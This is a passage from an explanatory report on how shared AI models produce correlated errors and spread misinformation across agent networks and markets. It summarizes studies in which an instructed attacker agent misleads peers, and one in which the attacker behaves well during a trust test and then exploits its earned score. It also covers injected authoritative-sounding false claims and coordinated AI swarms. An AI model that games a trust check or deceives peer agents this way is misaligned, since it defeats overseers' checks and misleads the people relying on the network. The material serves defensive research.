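| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Numerical estimates | 15 | 0.64–0.67 | 1.4–1.5 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Judging answers | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |

The last column is calculated from the formula, and for the six judges it matches the paper's figure of 1.88. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites earlier research in which human forecasters usually showed correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, so three of them would be worth between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones. The comparison with the models is loose because the human forecasters answered different questions. Answers in the models' training data could also distort the result, but the correlation was 0.78 on the 414 questions that remained after a check for such leaks.

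Averaging removes only part of the error in the numerical estimates. When researchers asked the same small model the same question repeatedly, the random variation between its answers was practically uncorrelated, so averaging cancels it. The model's typical error on that question remained, and other models tended to share it. The raw correlation between models was 0.83, but a few questions with enormous answers inflated it, so the table gives the more robust range. Mistakes in the answer key could also create shared errors. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having such mistakes, and removing them changed the average error by only about 5%.

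Some combinations of models are much more independent. In the judging test, the errors of frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The open-weight models were less accurate, however, so mixing them in trades some accuracy for independence.

A majority vote among models can do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a user without an answer key could not have known which one that was.

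For systemic risk, the cases where every model fails matter most, and the average correlation between models predicts them poorly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 frontier models in a pool failed on 16 of 480 questions in a mixed set and 6 of 200 in a hard set, about 3% of each. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation predicted far fewer joint failures, even when the pool contained only one model per provider. The exact rate is uncertain because there were so few joint failures. A wider test in the same paper covered 67 models from 21 families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

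All these tests use questions with known answers, and most are multiple choice, so they provide little evidence about free-form answers or planted claims. Assistants can also make the same error in free-form answers, as when three of the four in the EBU and BBC study named the wrong pope.

### How a more accurate model can worsen decisions

Sharing a model can lower the quality of decisions even when nobody has planted a falsehood and the shared model is the most accurate one available. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of those made by the other firm's evaluator, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order,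 each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

The theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either ranking must be better on average than the second choice in that ranking. Second, the firm that hires last must do better on average when its competitor used a less accurate ranking. If both hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt, whatever the other does. Yet the two people hired would be better overall if both firms had kept their human evaluators.

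The firm that hires last bears the loss. If it uses the shared ranking, it gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it would get that ranking's first choice whenever the two rankings had different top candidates, and would be no worse off when they had the same one. If the algorithm is accurate enough, it makes up for this disadvantage, so each firm adopts it. But a firm that adopts it also tends to leave its competitor with a worse candidate, and neither firm considers this when it decides. Hospitals looking for a substitute for a scarce pump could end up in the same position, with latecomers moving down a single list instead of consulting a new one.

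The loss is about 4% in the paper's simplest numerical example, which has three candidates. It is larger in others, and Kleinberg and Raghavan construct cases in which the firms end up worse off than if they had hired nobody. They also give cases in which sharing a ranking does no harm. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference, and under another, with 15 candidates, the firm that hires last does better with its competitor's ranking than with an independent one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The theorem therefore shows that a more accurate shared model can make a group's decisions worse, but not that it usually does or that the harm is large.

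### Loss and contagion in a fleet of agents

Agents that run on one model can also fail together and pass the failure on. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyse this mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* for a fleet, a group of agents built on the same model. They work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names. Their paper is preliminary, and they chose its parameters for illustration rather than estimating them from data.

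In Nagaraj and Lee's basic model, each agent has private losses, which are independent of other agents' losses, and shared losses, which hit every agent at once, for instance after a faulty model update. Suppose private losses average 0.15, and a shared event causes each agent a loss of 1 and happens 3% of the time. The expected loss per agent is then 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst outcomes, here the worst 5%. In a very large fleet, private losses average out to 0.15 per agent every time, so the shared events all fall in the worst 5% of outcomes and make up three fifths of them. The expected shortfall per agent is therefore 0.15 + 3/5 = 0.75.

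In general, if private losses average μ and a shared event of size M has probability p, where p is no greater than t, the expected shortfall over the worst fraction t of outcomes approaches μ + Mp/t as the number of agents grows. This limit does not depend on the number of agents, just as ρσ² does not depend on N. Their simulation with 2,048 agents gave an expected shortfall of 0.752. Without the shared event, it would fall towards 0.15 as more agents were added.

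Contagion depends on the branching ratio β, the average number of other agents to which each compromised agent passes the problem. If each agent has links to ten others and passes the problem along each link with a probability of 8%, the ratio is 0.8 and an outbreak dies out after a few agents. Above a ratio of one, an outbreak can reach a fixed fraction S of the fleet, where S = 1 − e^(−βS). If the probability rises to 20%, the ratio becomes 2 and a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents.

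Using different models across the fleet can make a fault less likely to pass from one agent to the next, which lowers the branching ratio and may bring it below one. Dividing the fleet into isolated segments limits how far an outbreak can spread. With a branching ratio of 2 and 16 equal segments, an outbreak that starts from one compromised agent can reach at most 5% of the fleet. In Nagaraj and Lee's theorem, the threshold stays at one and segmentation doesn't change the branching ratio inside a segment, although they write in their abstract that both measures lower the threshold.

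The 5% limit applies only if the problem starts with a single agent. An attacker who compromises one agent in each of the 16 segments can still reach 80% of the fleet. A false web page that agents in every segment read would have the same effect without any attacker, so segmentation protects against misinformation only if the segments also use different sources. Segmentation can also fail if agents can persuade one another across the boundaries. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, technical links alone have a branching ratio of 0.8, and persuasion adds 0.4, which takes the fleet past the threshold.

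Nagaraj and Lee also show that giving every agent a different model may not be enough to prevent correlated losses. Suppose agents respond to what their peers do, and respond more strongly under stress. If each agent adds half of its peers' average loss to its own, an average loss of 0.15 grows to 0.30 as the added losses feed back through the fleet. When this happens to all agents in the same stressful periods, their losses rise together. Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption that agents respond more strongly under stress a conjecture, and no experiment has yet tested it.

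### The case for a shared accurate model

A shared model spreads correct answers as efficiently as wrong ones, and one good model may be better than several worse ones. The variance formula shows that when ρ = 0.5, the average of any number of equally good models has a variance of at least 0.5σ², so a single model with a lower variance does better than their average. The best model also beat the vote in the Colombian law test. A shared model also speeds up corrections, since the provider can fix an answer for everyone at once.

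Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés and found that relying on the same or similar models had mixed effects. They compared firms that all used one randomly chosen model, firms that each picked a model at random, and firms that used the newest model from each of five companies. The newest models made more similar errors than randomly chosen ones, yet firms that used them hired the best applicants. Firms that all used the same randomly chosen model hired the worst applicants, although applicants who got jobs in that market were more likely to get one they wanted.

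Shared errors still shut some people out. In a separate simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. Even when each firm picked its model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the 20% does not measure unfair rejections.

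Average accuracy is enough to compare one shared model with several independent ones only if harm grows in proportion to the number of people who are wrong. Suppose ten models each serve a tenth of the hospitals, and each falsely reports a shortage for 1% of products, independently of the others. A better model that serves all the hospitals makes this error for only 0.5% of products, so it misinforms half as many buyers in total. But if a maker's stock can absorb early orders from up to a fifth of the hospitals, at least three of the ten models must be wrong about the same product to cause a real shortage. That happens for about one product in 9,000, compared with one in 200 for the single model.

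Real models fall between these extremes. Competing models share many of their errors, so a hospital that switches to a less popular one loses accuracy and gains less protection than it would if the models' errors were independent.

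## How one agent can shift the beliefs of a whole network

A purchasing agent can get a false report of a pump shortage from a model or another agent. One agent reports the shortage, a second takes the report into account, and a third receives it from both. How far the error spreads depends on whose reports each agent uses and how firmly it holds its earlier beliefs. Social scientists modeled this process in groups of people, and researchers have begun to test those models on groups of AI agents.

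### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest of these models in 1974. Each agent starts with a belief between 0 and 1, for instance the probability it gives to a pump shortage. In every round, it replaces this belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the agents it listens to, possibly including its own:

new belief of agent i = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ × current belief of agent j

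Here Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If every agent hears every other at least indirectly, and the agents do not swap beliefs back and forth forever, they all end up with the same belief, which is a weighted average of their initial beliefs. An agent's influence weight s is the weight of its initial belief in this average.

Influence weights satisfy sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢTᵢⱼ, so agent j gains influence from each listener i in proportion to the listener's own influence, sᵢ, and the attention the listener pays to j, Tᵢⱼ. A few influential listeners can therefore give an agent more influence than a large audience. Google's PageRank ranks web pages on a similar principle.

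Suppose a small data service exchanges stock reports with n − 1 purchasing agents. The service averages everyone's beliefs, including its own, while each purchasing agent gives half its weight to the service and half to itself. This gives the service an influence weight of n/(3n − 2), which is 0.375 in a network of six, 0.336 in a network of 101, and never less than one third. If the service starts at 1 and a hundred purchasing agents start at 0, all their beliefs converge to about 0.34. If all 101 participants gave every belief equal weight, they would converge to about 0.01.

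Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved that a large group converges on the truth if and only if the largest influence weight goes to zero as the group grows. They assume initial beliefs are independent and right on average, and that each has a variance of at least σ², so nobody starts out knowing the answer.

The reason is similar to the one for averaging models. The variance of the final belief is the sum of the initial variances, each multiplied by the square of that agent's influence weight. If the largest weight is s, this sum is at least s²σ², so some error remains unless s goes to zero. Conversely, a belief between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, and the squared weights add up to at most s, so the variance of the final belief is at most s/4, which goes to zero with s. The data service keeps a weight of at least one third,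 so at least a ninth of its error variance remains however many agents join.

A small group can have the same effect as one agent. Golub and Jackson show that a large network fails to learn the truth if everyone in it gives some minimum attention, even indirectly, to a group that stays small as the network grows. They also show that the speed of agreement is unrelated to its accuracy. If all agents copy one source, they agree after a single round but share any error it made.

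Agents that run on the same model do not start with independent errors, so the theorem, which assumes independence, can understate the error in their final belief. If their errors have correlation ρ and equal variance σ², and agent i has influence weight sᵢ, the variance of the final belief is [(1 − ρ)Σsᵢ² + ρ]σ². With equal weights, this is the formula for averaging N models. The ρσ² term, which comes from the error the agents share, remains even in a network with no influential agent.

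### Agents that hold on to their first belief

An agent that listens only to itself never moves in DeGroot's model. If all the others hear it, directly or through others, and nobody else is immovable, they all eventually adopt its belief. A deployed model comes close to this position between updates, since nothing its users conclude changes it until the provider retrains it. But the model assumes that the other agents forget their own evidence completely. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen dropped this assumption in 1990 by adding stubbornness γ, the weight an agent keeps on its initial belief whatever others say:

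new belief = γ × initial belief + (1 − γ) × weighted average of others' current beliefs

A simple case shows how much this changes. (The calculation applies the model directly and does not come from a published study.) Suppose N agents all listen to one another equally. One is immovable at belief 1, and the other N − 1 start at 0 with stubbornness γ and have no other inertia. Call the level at which they settle x. Each of them hears one agent at 1 and N − 2 agents at x, so

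x = (1 − γ)[1 + (N − 2)x]/(N − 1), which gives x = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ(N − 2))

When the other agents have no stubbornness (γ = 0), their beliefs all end at 1, whatever the group size N. With moderate stubbornness (γ = 0.3), larger groups shift less. Their beliefs end at 0.32 if N is 6, at 0.19 if N is 11, and at 0.02 if N is 101.

A larger group also helps a little when γ = 0, because its beliefs shift more slowly. In each round, the ordinary agents close 1/(N − 1) of their remaining distance to the immovable agent. After ten rounds, they have closed 89% of the initial distance in a group of six but only 10% in a group of 101, so agents that confer briefly may act before they get near the final belief.

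The protection disappears if the immovable agent holds a fixed share of everyone's attention. When the others give it a share w, their beliefs settle at (1 − γ)w/(γ + (1 − γ)w), which does not depend on the network's size, N. With γ = 0.3 and w = 0.5, this value is 0.54. New agents that consult the same popular service therefore do not dilute its influence.

### How well the model fits AI agents

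*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested the Friedkin–Johnsen model on groups of four to eight agents running on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The agents answered multiple-choice questions that required either common sense or choosing a suitable software tool. They exchanged written arguments for ten rounds and stated a probability for every option in each round, without being told to use the model's equation.

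Fitted to all ten rounds, the model accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in stated beliefs, depending on the language model and the task. Fitted only up to round seven, it still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds. Predicting those rounds is easier than it sounds because beliefs usually settle in fewer than ten. The fitted version also has a second parameter for how slowly an agent moves away from its current belief, which makes a close fit easier. Still, it is surprising that such a simple equation can describe arguments in ordinary language.

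The researchers then instructed one agent in each group of six, the attacker, to defend a wrong answer. They measured how many of the other agents switched from the right answer to a wrong one, on questions that the whole group got right without an attacker. In a star-shaped network, the outer agents, called leaves, communicate only with a central hub. The middle column below comes from the Friedkin–Johnsen equation with γ = 0.3 and equal attention to all neighbours.

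| Position of the immovable agent | Average belief of the other five in the model | Agents turned from right to wrong in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.70 | 65% |
| Fully connected network | 0.32 | 33% |
| Leaf of a star | 0.18 | 24% |

The numbers match so closely partly by luck, since the value of γ is arbitrary and a belief of 0.32 is not the same as a third of agents changing their answers. The order of the rows is a better test because the model predicts the same order for any stubbornness strictly between 0 and 1. Abedini and colleagues found this order for every language model they tested, though some models were much easier to mislead than others. Larger groups generally resisted better, but size helped least when the attacker was the hub.

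Stubborn agents resist corrections as well as falsehoods. Suppose the immovable agent has phoned the pump maker and knows there is no shortage, while the ten others believe there is one. With γ = 0.3, the same formula applies, and the others move only 19% of the way towards the truth. Abedini and colleagues derive this drawback from the model and from earlier studies, and add that stubborn but incompetent agents can pull the whole group towards their own mistakes. In their experiments, instructing ordinary agents to be more stubborn and persuasive made most models harder to mislead, but did little for the smallest one, which had trouble keeping to its assigned manner.

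As an alternative, they let the owner of the network adjust how much the agents trust each other. In one version, every agent first answers ten questions whose answers the owner knows. The owner turns the results into trust scores, attaches them to the agents' messages, and instructs all agents to follow messages with high scores over a simple majority. In another version, the owner keeps updating the scores by checking the agents' answers to a random fifth of the later questions. The table gives the share of agents whose answers changed from right to wrong.

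| Language model | No trust scores | Scores from a first test | First test, which the attacker answers correctly on purpose | The same, plus later random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The scores work well against an attacker that always gives wrong answers. But an attacker that behaves well during the test earns a high score and can then exploit it. This raised the share for every model, from 9% to 95% for GPT-OSS 120B. Random checks repair much of the damage, but three of the five models remain easier to mislead than with no trust scores. The attacker in this experiment knows when the first test takes place, which Abedini and colleagues describe as the worst case. A more basic limit is that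 the owner needs questions with known answers, and a good record on those is only weak evidence that an agent is right about a pump shortage that began this morning.

### How a small error becomes a false consensus

The attackers in these experiments argue for their answers. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an error can spread without anyone defending it, because agents build their own work on what they receive. The study covers six widely used software frameworks for coordinating agents. The researchers gave the first agent in each team a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, then counted how many agents relied on it. They call the result a false consensus when the share of such agents exceeds a set threshold and stays above it for several rounds.

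In five of the six frameworks, the error eventually reached every agent, even in teams that included a reviewer. The shape of the network mostly affected how it got there:

- In a chain, where each agent hands its work to the next, the error advanced one agent at a time.
- In a star, it jumped to all the workers at once as soon as the hub had adopted it.
- In a mesh, where agents broadcast to one another, it reached almost everyone within three steps.

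Where the error started mattered more than the shape of the network. An error that started at the hub of a star infected every agent in both star-shaped frameworks, while one that started at a leaf infected 16% in one framework and 10% in the other. The leaf figures are similar to the 24% that Abedini and colleagues measured, but the hub figures are worse.

Xie and colleagues model the spread as an epidemic. In each round, an agent that relies on the error passes it to each listener with some probability, and agents drop the error at some rate. The error grows at first if that probability, multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of connections, exceeds the rate of dropping. For six agents, this eigenvalue is 5 if all hear one another and about 2.2 in a star with messages in both directions. The fitted rates of dropping were between zero and 2.5% per round, so agents that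 had adopted the error almost never gave it up. In a strictly one-way chain, the eigenvalue is zero, so the criterion is never met, yet an error can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues treat the criterion as a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated forecast.

The study also argues that later corrections leave more work to redo. Agents had done one round of work based on the error when it was corrected at the second step, and 3.9 rounds when it was corrected at the sixth. This measure mostly reflects elapsed time, so it shows how much work someone would have to redo, but not whether the agents accept the correction.

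In a separate set of tests, the false claim arrived from outside in an ordinary message, and its effect on the final result depended heavily on how it was presented. A plainly stated claim rarely changed the result, although it did in 47% of runs for one combination of framework and task. When the researchers made the claim look authoritative or urgent, it succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. CrewAI has the same basic star-shaped layout as LangGraph, one of the other five, so details of how a framework routes and approves messages must matter too.

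Asking agents to check their own messages left only 32% of runs free of the error. The researchers' defence breaks every message into single claims, compares them with a record of confirmed claims, and sends back any that contradict it. This kept 89% to 94% of runs free of the error, depending on how thoroughly it checked uncertain claims. The models had to process between 21,000 and 58,000 tokens (word fragments) for each successful run, up from about 13,000.

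### When discussion helps

Discussion can also protect a group. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which no agent tries to deceive the others but some have read a false passage. In the first version, from June 2026, they reported that debate reduced the damage compared with a single agent, especially when most agents had not seen the passage. In a revised version, they keep this result but attribute most of the protection to simple outvoting.

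The study used three open-weight models and questions about common sense, morality and facts. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant or empty text usually lowered it by no more than six. It made little difference whether the passage read like a rumour, propaganda or plain fact. For the debates, the researchers used only passages that two language models had judged misleading, so the results show the effect of unusually strong misinformation.

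To measure the effect of discussion, Becker and colleagues compared debates among three agents with majority votes among three separate answers from the same model, keeping the number of false passages the same. When one of the three had read the false passage, debate was never significantly better than voting. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others, whereas in a vote the other two answers outnumbered its own. When two or all three were misinformed, debate was better than voting by up to 24 points for two of the models but helped the third only on some tasks. Three misinformed agents still did 16 to 45 points worse after a debate than one agent that had never seen the passage.

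The misinformed agent had more effect than the others because it disagreed more often and because of when it spoke. The others adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in 0% to 17% when it spoke first. It was no more persuasive than any other agent, and those that disagreed with it were, if anything, less likely to adopt its answer than that of another dissenting agent.

True information often spread better than false information. On the common-sense questions, one correctly informed agent gave the group 48% to 81% of the benefit that three gave, while one misinformed agent did 25% to 28% of the damage that three did. The gap was smaller on factual questions, and for one model it disappeared.

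These results look much more reassuring than the spread to every agent that Xie and colleagues observed, probably mainly because the agents in the debates had evidence of their own. They could answer a common-sense question from their training, whereas agents that received a notice about a company's data source had nothing to compare it with. In terms of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the agents that received the notice had no initial belief to be stubborn about. A report of a pump shortage is more like the notice than the common-sense question, because a model can't learn from its training how many pumps are in the warehouse today.

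How a group decides also affects its accuracy. When one of three agents was misinformed, voting was 6 to 13 points more accurate than letting the last speaker decide, on moral questions and, for one model, on common-sense questions. When all three were misinformed, letting the last speaker decide was at least as accurate as voting. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points in fully misinformed groups that voted, and did not measurably reduce accuracy when the information was true. Adding an agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never improved the result, which is consistent with the failure of reviewers in Xie and colleagues' teams.

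An outvoted agent also usually keeps its mistake. In debates among five agents, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. This does no harm if the group gives a single answer by majority vote, but hospitals' agents each act on their own belief about whether there is a shortage. If a third of them still believe there is one, that third will order early.

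### One controller with many agents

Outvoting protects a group only if the votes come from different participants. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of swarms of AI agents that coordinate, join online communities and create the appearance of a consensus.

The earlier calculation extends to a controller with several agents. If m of the N agents are fixed at belief 1 and the others start at 0, the others settle at (1 − γ)m/(m + γ(N − m − 1)). With γ = 0.3 and 101 agents, a controller with one agent moves the others to 0.02. Ten agents move them to 0.19, the same as one agent in a group of 11, and twenty move them to 0.32, the same as one in a group of six. A larger network therefore offers no extra protection if the controller adds agents in proportion to its size.

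A swarm can also mislead a network that seems to meet Golub and Jackson's condition. Suppose a controller runs a tenth of all agents, and every agent has the same influence weight. As the network grows, each agent's weight goes to zero, but the combined weight of the controller's agents stays at 10%. The theorem does not cover this network because it assumes that initial beliefs are independent, and the controller's agents all start with the same belief. Measuring the controller's influence requires adding up the weights of all its agents, which outsiders can do only if they know which agents it controls.

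An agent is also more likely to adopt a claim when several senders repeat it. In the mesh networks of Xie and colleagues, the fitted probability that one sender passes on an error in a round is 37%. Their model treats senders as independent, so three senders raise the probability to 75%. The receiving agent cannot discount the second and third messages if it cannot tell that they have the same origin.

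These calculations assume that a swarm keeps the other participants' attention and that nobody recognises it, but real swarms may fail at both. Schroeder and colleagues write that the eventual impact of swarms is not predetermined. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risk in Mali and Ethiopia, describes swarms as a plausible near-future development whose full capabilities are still emerging. It recommends that researchers define observable signs of a swarm, such as how long its accounts persist, how they divide up tasks and how they adapt to responses.

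## What misinformation does in markets run partly by AI agents

In a market, a false claim can influence people who have never come across it. Traders who believe a false report of a pump shortage buy or sell the pump maker's shares, which moves a public price, and other traders may react to the price alone. By contrast, a hospital that believes the report orders pumps, which at first only the maker notices.

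### How information becomes a price

Suppose a share trades at $100 and a trader estimates it is worth $120. The trader buys, and because each purchase uses up the cheapest offers, the price rises towards $120. Other people see the rise and may infer that somebody has good news. The price therefore combines many traders' estimates, with more weight on those backed by more money. An order based on a false report moves the price as much as one based on a true report.

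Financial markets also pay people to correct errors. Anyone who knows that good news is false can sell at the inflated price and profit when the price falls back. But this works only if enough well-informed traders can check the claim in time and have the money to trade against it.

Simulated markets are a good test of what misinformation does because researchers set the true value of a share and can measure how far the price is from it in every round. In real markets, nobody knows a share's true value, so the error in its price can't be measured exactly. The clearest evidence there comes from cases in which a single false message visibly moved prices.

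### False messages that moved prices

| Date | False claim | Largest move | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Explosions at the White House have injured President Obama (hackers posted this from the Associated Press's Twitter account) | US shares down about 1% | Within minutes |
| May 2023 | An explosion has hit the area near the Pentagon (a fake image, probably AI-generated) | US shares down about 0.3% | Within minutes |
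| April 2025 | President Trump is considering a 90-day pause in most tariffs | US shares up more than 7% | Nearly all of the gain gone within the morning |
| March 2026 | The US Navy has escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz | US crude oil down as much as 19% from the previous day | Partial by the end of the day |

The tariff claim distorted a Fox News interview in which Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett, asked about a 90-day pause, said only that the president would decide. *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025) reconstructs what followed. Share prices began to climb at 10:09. At 10:11, an X account with nearly 700 followers posted that Hassett had confirmed Trump was considering a pause. Two minutes later, an anonymous account called Walter Bloomberg, which has no connection to the news agency, repeated this to its 850,000 followers. CNBC repeated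 the claim while trying to explain the rally, and Reuters ran a story crediting CNBC. At 10:33, CNBC reported that the White House had denied the claim.

Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) described an 8% swing in about 30 minutes, which The Journal's *How one tweet sent the US stock market on a $2.4 trillion rollercoaster* valued at $2.4 trillion. Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*, traced the episode to Walter Bloomberg's post, but prices had already been rising for four minutes when it appeared. That account's owner told the *Wall Street Journal* that the market's movement had helped convince them the headline was credible. The rumour had presumably already raised prices, and the rise then served as evidence for the rumour, much as longer delivery times did for the pump shortage. The owner of the smaller account said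 that trading desks had been circulating the headline since 10:09, but nobody has established who wrote it.

Two days later, Trump announced a real 90-day pause for all countries except China. The headline had still misreported what Hassett said, but anyone who bought because of it and held on was right about the policy.

The tanker claim came from an official source. A post on Energy Secretary Chris Wright's X account announced the escort on 10 March 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran. His department deleted the post within minutes, and the White House confirmed that no escort had taken place. *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that US crude fell by as much as 19% and that a fund tied to oil futures lost $84 million of its market value in ten minutes. Wright later blamed a miscommunication in his department (Bloomberg, *Wright Says He Takes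 ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post*, 2026).

The post probably caused only part of the 19% fall, which is measured from the previous day's close. Bloomberg's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) said that prices "extended declines", so oil was already falling. The low was $76.73 a barrel, according to Financial News (2026), which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. AllMind AI's *Deleted social media post from Trump’s energy secretary*, an automated news summary, says oil closed at $83.45, down 12%. On these figures, oil had recovered a little over a third of its fall by the close. The remaining drop may have had other causes, since Trump had said the day before that the war was almost over.

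The two recent moves were much larger than the earlier ones, probably because traders were already waiting for this news. In all four cases, an authority could deny the claim within about half an hour. But it might take days for anyone to deny a false report about a small manufacturer's stock of valves, and few traders would have both the knowledge and the money to bet against it.

### Whether AI agents have caused such a move

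According to NBC News, many investors in April 2025 used software that scans headlines for signals to buy or sell. Such software long predates today's language models, so this does not show that AI agents drove the rally. The accounts of the 2026 oil price fall do not mention AI agents.

Two company blogs claim that AI agents have already crashed markets. BlockEden.xyz's *The February Wick* (2026) describes 15,000 agents with nearly the same strategy selling cryptocurrency within three seconds after a news event. CallSphere's *AI Agents Cause First Major Financial Trading Incident* reports that agents caused the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to fall 2.3% in March 2026, erasing about $500 million from a group of technology shares. A 2.3% fall in the whole index would erase more than a trillion dollars. No exchange, regulator or established news outlet appears to have confirmed either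 event.

In a better-documented case from February 2026, Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency trading agent built by an OpenAI employee, sent its entire holdings of one token, worth $441,000, to a social media user who had pleaded for a small donation. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) describes the case. The agent failed badly but added almost no systemic risk, because no other participant relied on it.

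A text can also move prices when nobody takes it for fact. The same month, Citrini Research published an essay written as a memo from 2028, describing mass unemployment caused by AI. It contributed to an estimated $300 billion sell-off, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk*. People wrote the essay and labelled it as hypothetical, so it was not misinformation. Its effect shows how hard it would be to prove that a false claim caused a fall in prices, rather than an existing worry that the claim raised.

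### Whether better models trade more alike

There is little evidence from real markets, so the most direct test of AI traders comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). It separates each trader's order into two parts. One is proportional to the gap between the asset's true value and its price, so it pushes the price towards the true value. The other contains everything else, such as reactions to recent price trends or analysts' opinions. In a large market, the uncorrelated portions of this second part average out across traders and only the correlated portion remains, as with errors when many models are averaged.

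In the first experiment, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios with different gaps, price trends, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part explained by the gap, and correlated the remainder for all 21 pairs of models. The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, whether capability was measured by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by user ratings. Having the same provider made no significant difference. However many such models were averaged, a variance of 0.010 would remain, compared with 0.021 for one model, so even a large group would reduce variance only about as much as two independent traders.

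The 21 pairs are not independent observations. Each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could shift six data points at once, and the reported significance levels (about 0.001 or less) make the results look more certain than they should. The finding about providers is weaker, because an appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of these include only three pairs from the same provider. Kim and colleagues, who compared far more models, did find that models from the same developer made more similar errors. It is therefore too early to conclude, as Ross and colleagues do, that using more providers would not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

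The models' remainders could also be correlated without being errors, since all the models read the same analysts' views and could share a sensible reaction to them. Small models may simply answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with the other models. The two measures of capability disagree sharply about GPT-5.4 nano, which has the second-lowest test score of the eight models but the third-highest user rating. The result holds for both measures, which is somewhat reassuring, but its size could easily change with a larger set of models.

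### AI traders with accurate information

The second experiment put AI agents into a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. Each market combined agents running on one model with noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The agents saw recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a slightly inaccurate signal of the true value. After each round, the price changed by the rule

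new price = old price + δ × (units bought − units sold)/N

where N is the number of traders and δ measures how strongly orders move the price. The more of the noise traders Ross and colleagues replaced with AI agents, the closer the price stayed to the true value. This held for all three models, with five runs for each condition.

The models differed in how strongly they responded to the gap between value and price. This sensitivity, λ, is the number of extra units an agent orders for each dollar of the gap. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the highest sensitivity, 1.51, and the smallest average price error when all traders were AI agents, $1.33. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a sensitivity of 1.25 and an error of $1.69. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, traded most cautiously, with a sensitivity of 1.15, and had the largest error, $2.10. Three models are too few to establish a general relationship,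 but the order matches what the price rule predicts.

If a share a of the traders are AI agents, their orders close an average fraction aδλ of the gap in each round. If δλ is 0.2, the gap halves in about three rounds when all the traders are AI agents, and in about 17 when a fifth of them are. These figures are illustrative and ignore limits on cash and holdings. Since the noise traders know nothing and the agents can read roughly the right answer, it is unsurprising that the agents improved the price. A comparison with a simple program that trades on the same signal would have shown whether language models add anything.

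### The same traders with false commentary

In the third experiment, the agents also read eight pieces of market commentary in every round. In one version, these were ordinary remarks with mixed views. In the other, all eight claimed that the signal overstated the true value by 25% to 30% and told the agents to trade on a lower estimate. The signal was as accurate as before.

When the agents read ordinary commentary, every order they placed moved the price towards the true value. When they all read the same false commentary, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. The average price error grew with the number of AI agents. When all traders were agents, it was five to seven times as large as in a market made up only of noise traders, who trade at random.

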